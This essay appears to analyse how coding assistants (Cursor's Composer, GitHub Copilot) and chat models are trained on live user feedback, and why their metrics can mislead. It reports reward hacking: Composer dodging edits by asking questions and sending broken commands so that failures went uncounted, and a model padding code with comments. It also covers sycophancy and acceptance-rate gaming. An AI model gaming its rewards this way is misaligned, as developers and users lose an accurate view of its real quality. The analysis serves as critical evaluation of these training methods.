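Cursor says that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions has therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit is fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

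### Better code or better timing

A model can raise its acceptance rate without writing better code. If it simply withheld 21% of its suggestions, and programmers would have rejected all of those, the rate would rise by 26.6% (1/0.79 − 1), nearly as much as Cursor's 28% increase.

A realistic, imperfect filter comes close to the same result. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) analysed about 169,000 suggestions that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had made to 535 programmers at Microsoft. They trained a separate model to predict which suggestions the programmers would reject, without changing Copilot's own model. Of every 1,000 suggestions in their test data, programmers had accepted 225. A filter using these predictions could hide 253 of the 1,000, including about 13 that programmers had accepted. That would leave about 212 acceptances out of 747 suggestions,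 or 28%, about a quarter higher than the original 22.5%.

The filter would have removed about 6% of the suggestions programmers accepted, whereas the total accepted at Cursor stayed level. So Cursor's model may also have made somewhat better suggestions, although the two products and their users differ. Jackson and colleagues write that a high acceptance rate depends partly on when the model withholds suggestions. Good timing can help every programmer, so it can count as a capability gain at that task, but it isn't evidence of better code. To measure the code separately, testers could have the old and new models each produce a suggestion at the same logged moments, then run both through the project's tests.

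Stricter filtering can raise the acceptance rate while making the product less useful. Mozannar and colleagues describe a setting that hides 53% of suggestions. They estimate that the acceptance rate would reach 45.6%, though they expect this estimate is too high, and a direct count from their figures gives 38%. Either rate would look like a great improvement even though programmers would lose about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.

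Rewarding acceptance can also favour fragments, because the first few words of a solution are more likely to be right than the whole solution. Mozannar and colleagues used their acceptance predictor to score correct solutions to 164 short programming problems, cut off at different points. When the prompt already contained part of the solution, the highest-scoring piece ended within the first fifth of the remaining text on more than 60 problems. On at least 40, it was a single token.

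GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges this risk. The company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep, and checks whether code builds and passes tests. GitHub says that a newer model raised accepted-and-kept characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But an early version trained by reinforcement learning made its suggestions too long by padding the code with comments. GitHub doesn't report how the test pass rate changed between the old and new models, so the announcement is better evidence of usefulness than of correctness.

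### A coding agent trained on its users

Cursor later applied live training to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The software turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. The new version must pass fixed tests, including the company's own CursorBench, before users receive it.

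Cursor reports that, in a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. An edit that stays is better evidence of quality than an accepted suggestion, because the programmer has had time to run the code. But buggy code can also stay, and an agent can raise the share of edits that stay by avoiding difficult ones.

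At one point, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Composer had also learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training software discarded attempts that contained an invalid command. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

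Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done. This is true of failures users can see, but less so of a hidden security flaw, which a user may happily accept.

Some outside evidence suggests that Composer is strong at programming. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price. But Cursor built that version on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so we can't tell from the comparison how much live training added.

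### Turning a follow-up message into training data

Most people never rate an answer, but many reply to it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses those replies for self-distillation, replacing an expert's demonstration with the user's next message.

Suppose a user asks how many reviews came in last week, and the assistant answers, "Last week there were 412 reviews." The user replies, "Just the number, please." The software shows the model the original question again, this time with the user's reply attached, and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each word of its original answer. For each token yᵢ, the training signal is:

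Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

Here x is the conversation so far, o is the user's follow-up and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before token i. If the probability of opening with "Last" falls from 60% to 3%, the signal for that word is about −3, and training makes it less likely. If the probability of "412" at its place in the sentence doesn't change, the signal is zero. A follow-up on an unrelated topic should leave nearly every probability unchanged, so the model should learn very little from it.

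Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. They also tried 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The table gives scores before and after training:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, before → after | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, general requests | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 50.7 |
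| IFEval, precise instructions | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.4 |

The largest gain, 8.2 points, is on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers and selects one. This score is closer to a measure of approval than of correctness. Changes on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, which have answers that a program can check, range from −0.1 to 1.3 points. A gain of 1.1 points on IFEval is about six of its 541 prompts, so it could be noise. The smaller model's approval score rose sharply while its score on maths and coding fell.

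Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on the answers in the conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those answers. The users' reactions therefore seem to have carried useful information, and some of it helped with new requests from other people.

However, the method has not been fully tested in live use. The Qwen models learned from users' reactions to mistakes made by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which wrote the original answers. In a deployed system, users would react to the updated model, and any flaw that pleased them could grow with each update, as can happen in a click-based feedback loop.

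### Weights for one user or one company

The same method can adapt a model to one person. In a separate experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on replies from a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners. A judging model preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% of the time after 200. Training worked as well as or better than describing the user's tastes in the prompt.

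In another test, the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the model reversed what it had learned. So the earlier training had fitted the model to particular preferences, and became a handicap when they changed. The language model Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries, which may have exaggerated the gain. The win rate also doesn't show whether the summaries stayed accurate.

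A larger model learned three compatible preferences in turn, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless requests from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. The targeting that Williams and colleagues found could become even easier if each user had a separate set of weights, since the model would no longer need to work out whom it was talking to.

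Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to use this kind of training to tailor Composer to particular organisations, whose code often follows its own patterns. There are no published results yet. Testing a tailored model at another organisation would show how much of any gain came from knowledge specific to the first.

### When the users change along with the model

Field data can reveal effects that simulations and offline tests miss. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy within two days of the full release, after its own tests and a small trial had missed it. A developer can also measure how an update changes what people do, such as whether they keep the code the model writes, by assigning users at random to the old or new version.

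The people who use a system change over time, and an update can drive some of them away. Suppose an assistant has 500 beginners, who approve of 60% of its answers, and 500 experts, who approve of 40%. The average is 50%. An update then lowers approval by 2 points in both groups, and half the experts leave. Average approval rises to 51.3%, so comparing only the old and new averages would suggest that the assistant had improved, even though both groups approve of fewer of its answers.

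The people who give feedback can also change. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the assistant had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people had started sending feedback.

The tasks people bring can also change. If they bring harder problems to a tool they trust, the acceptance rate could stay the same even though the model has improved. A fixed set of tasks would reveal the improvement. Cursor runs fixed tests on every new version of Composer, but its report on live training doesn't include the scores.
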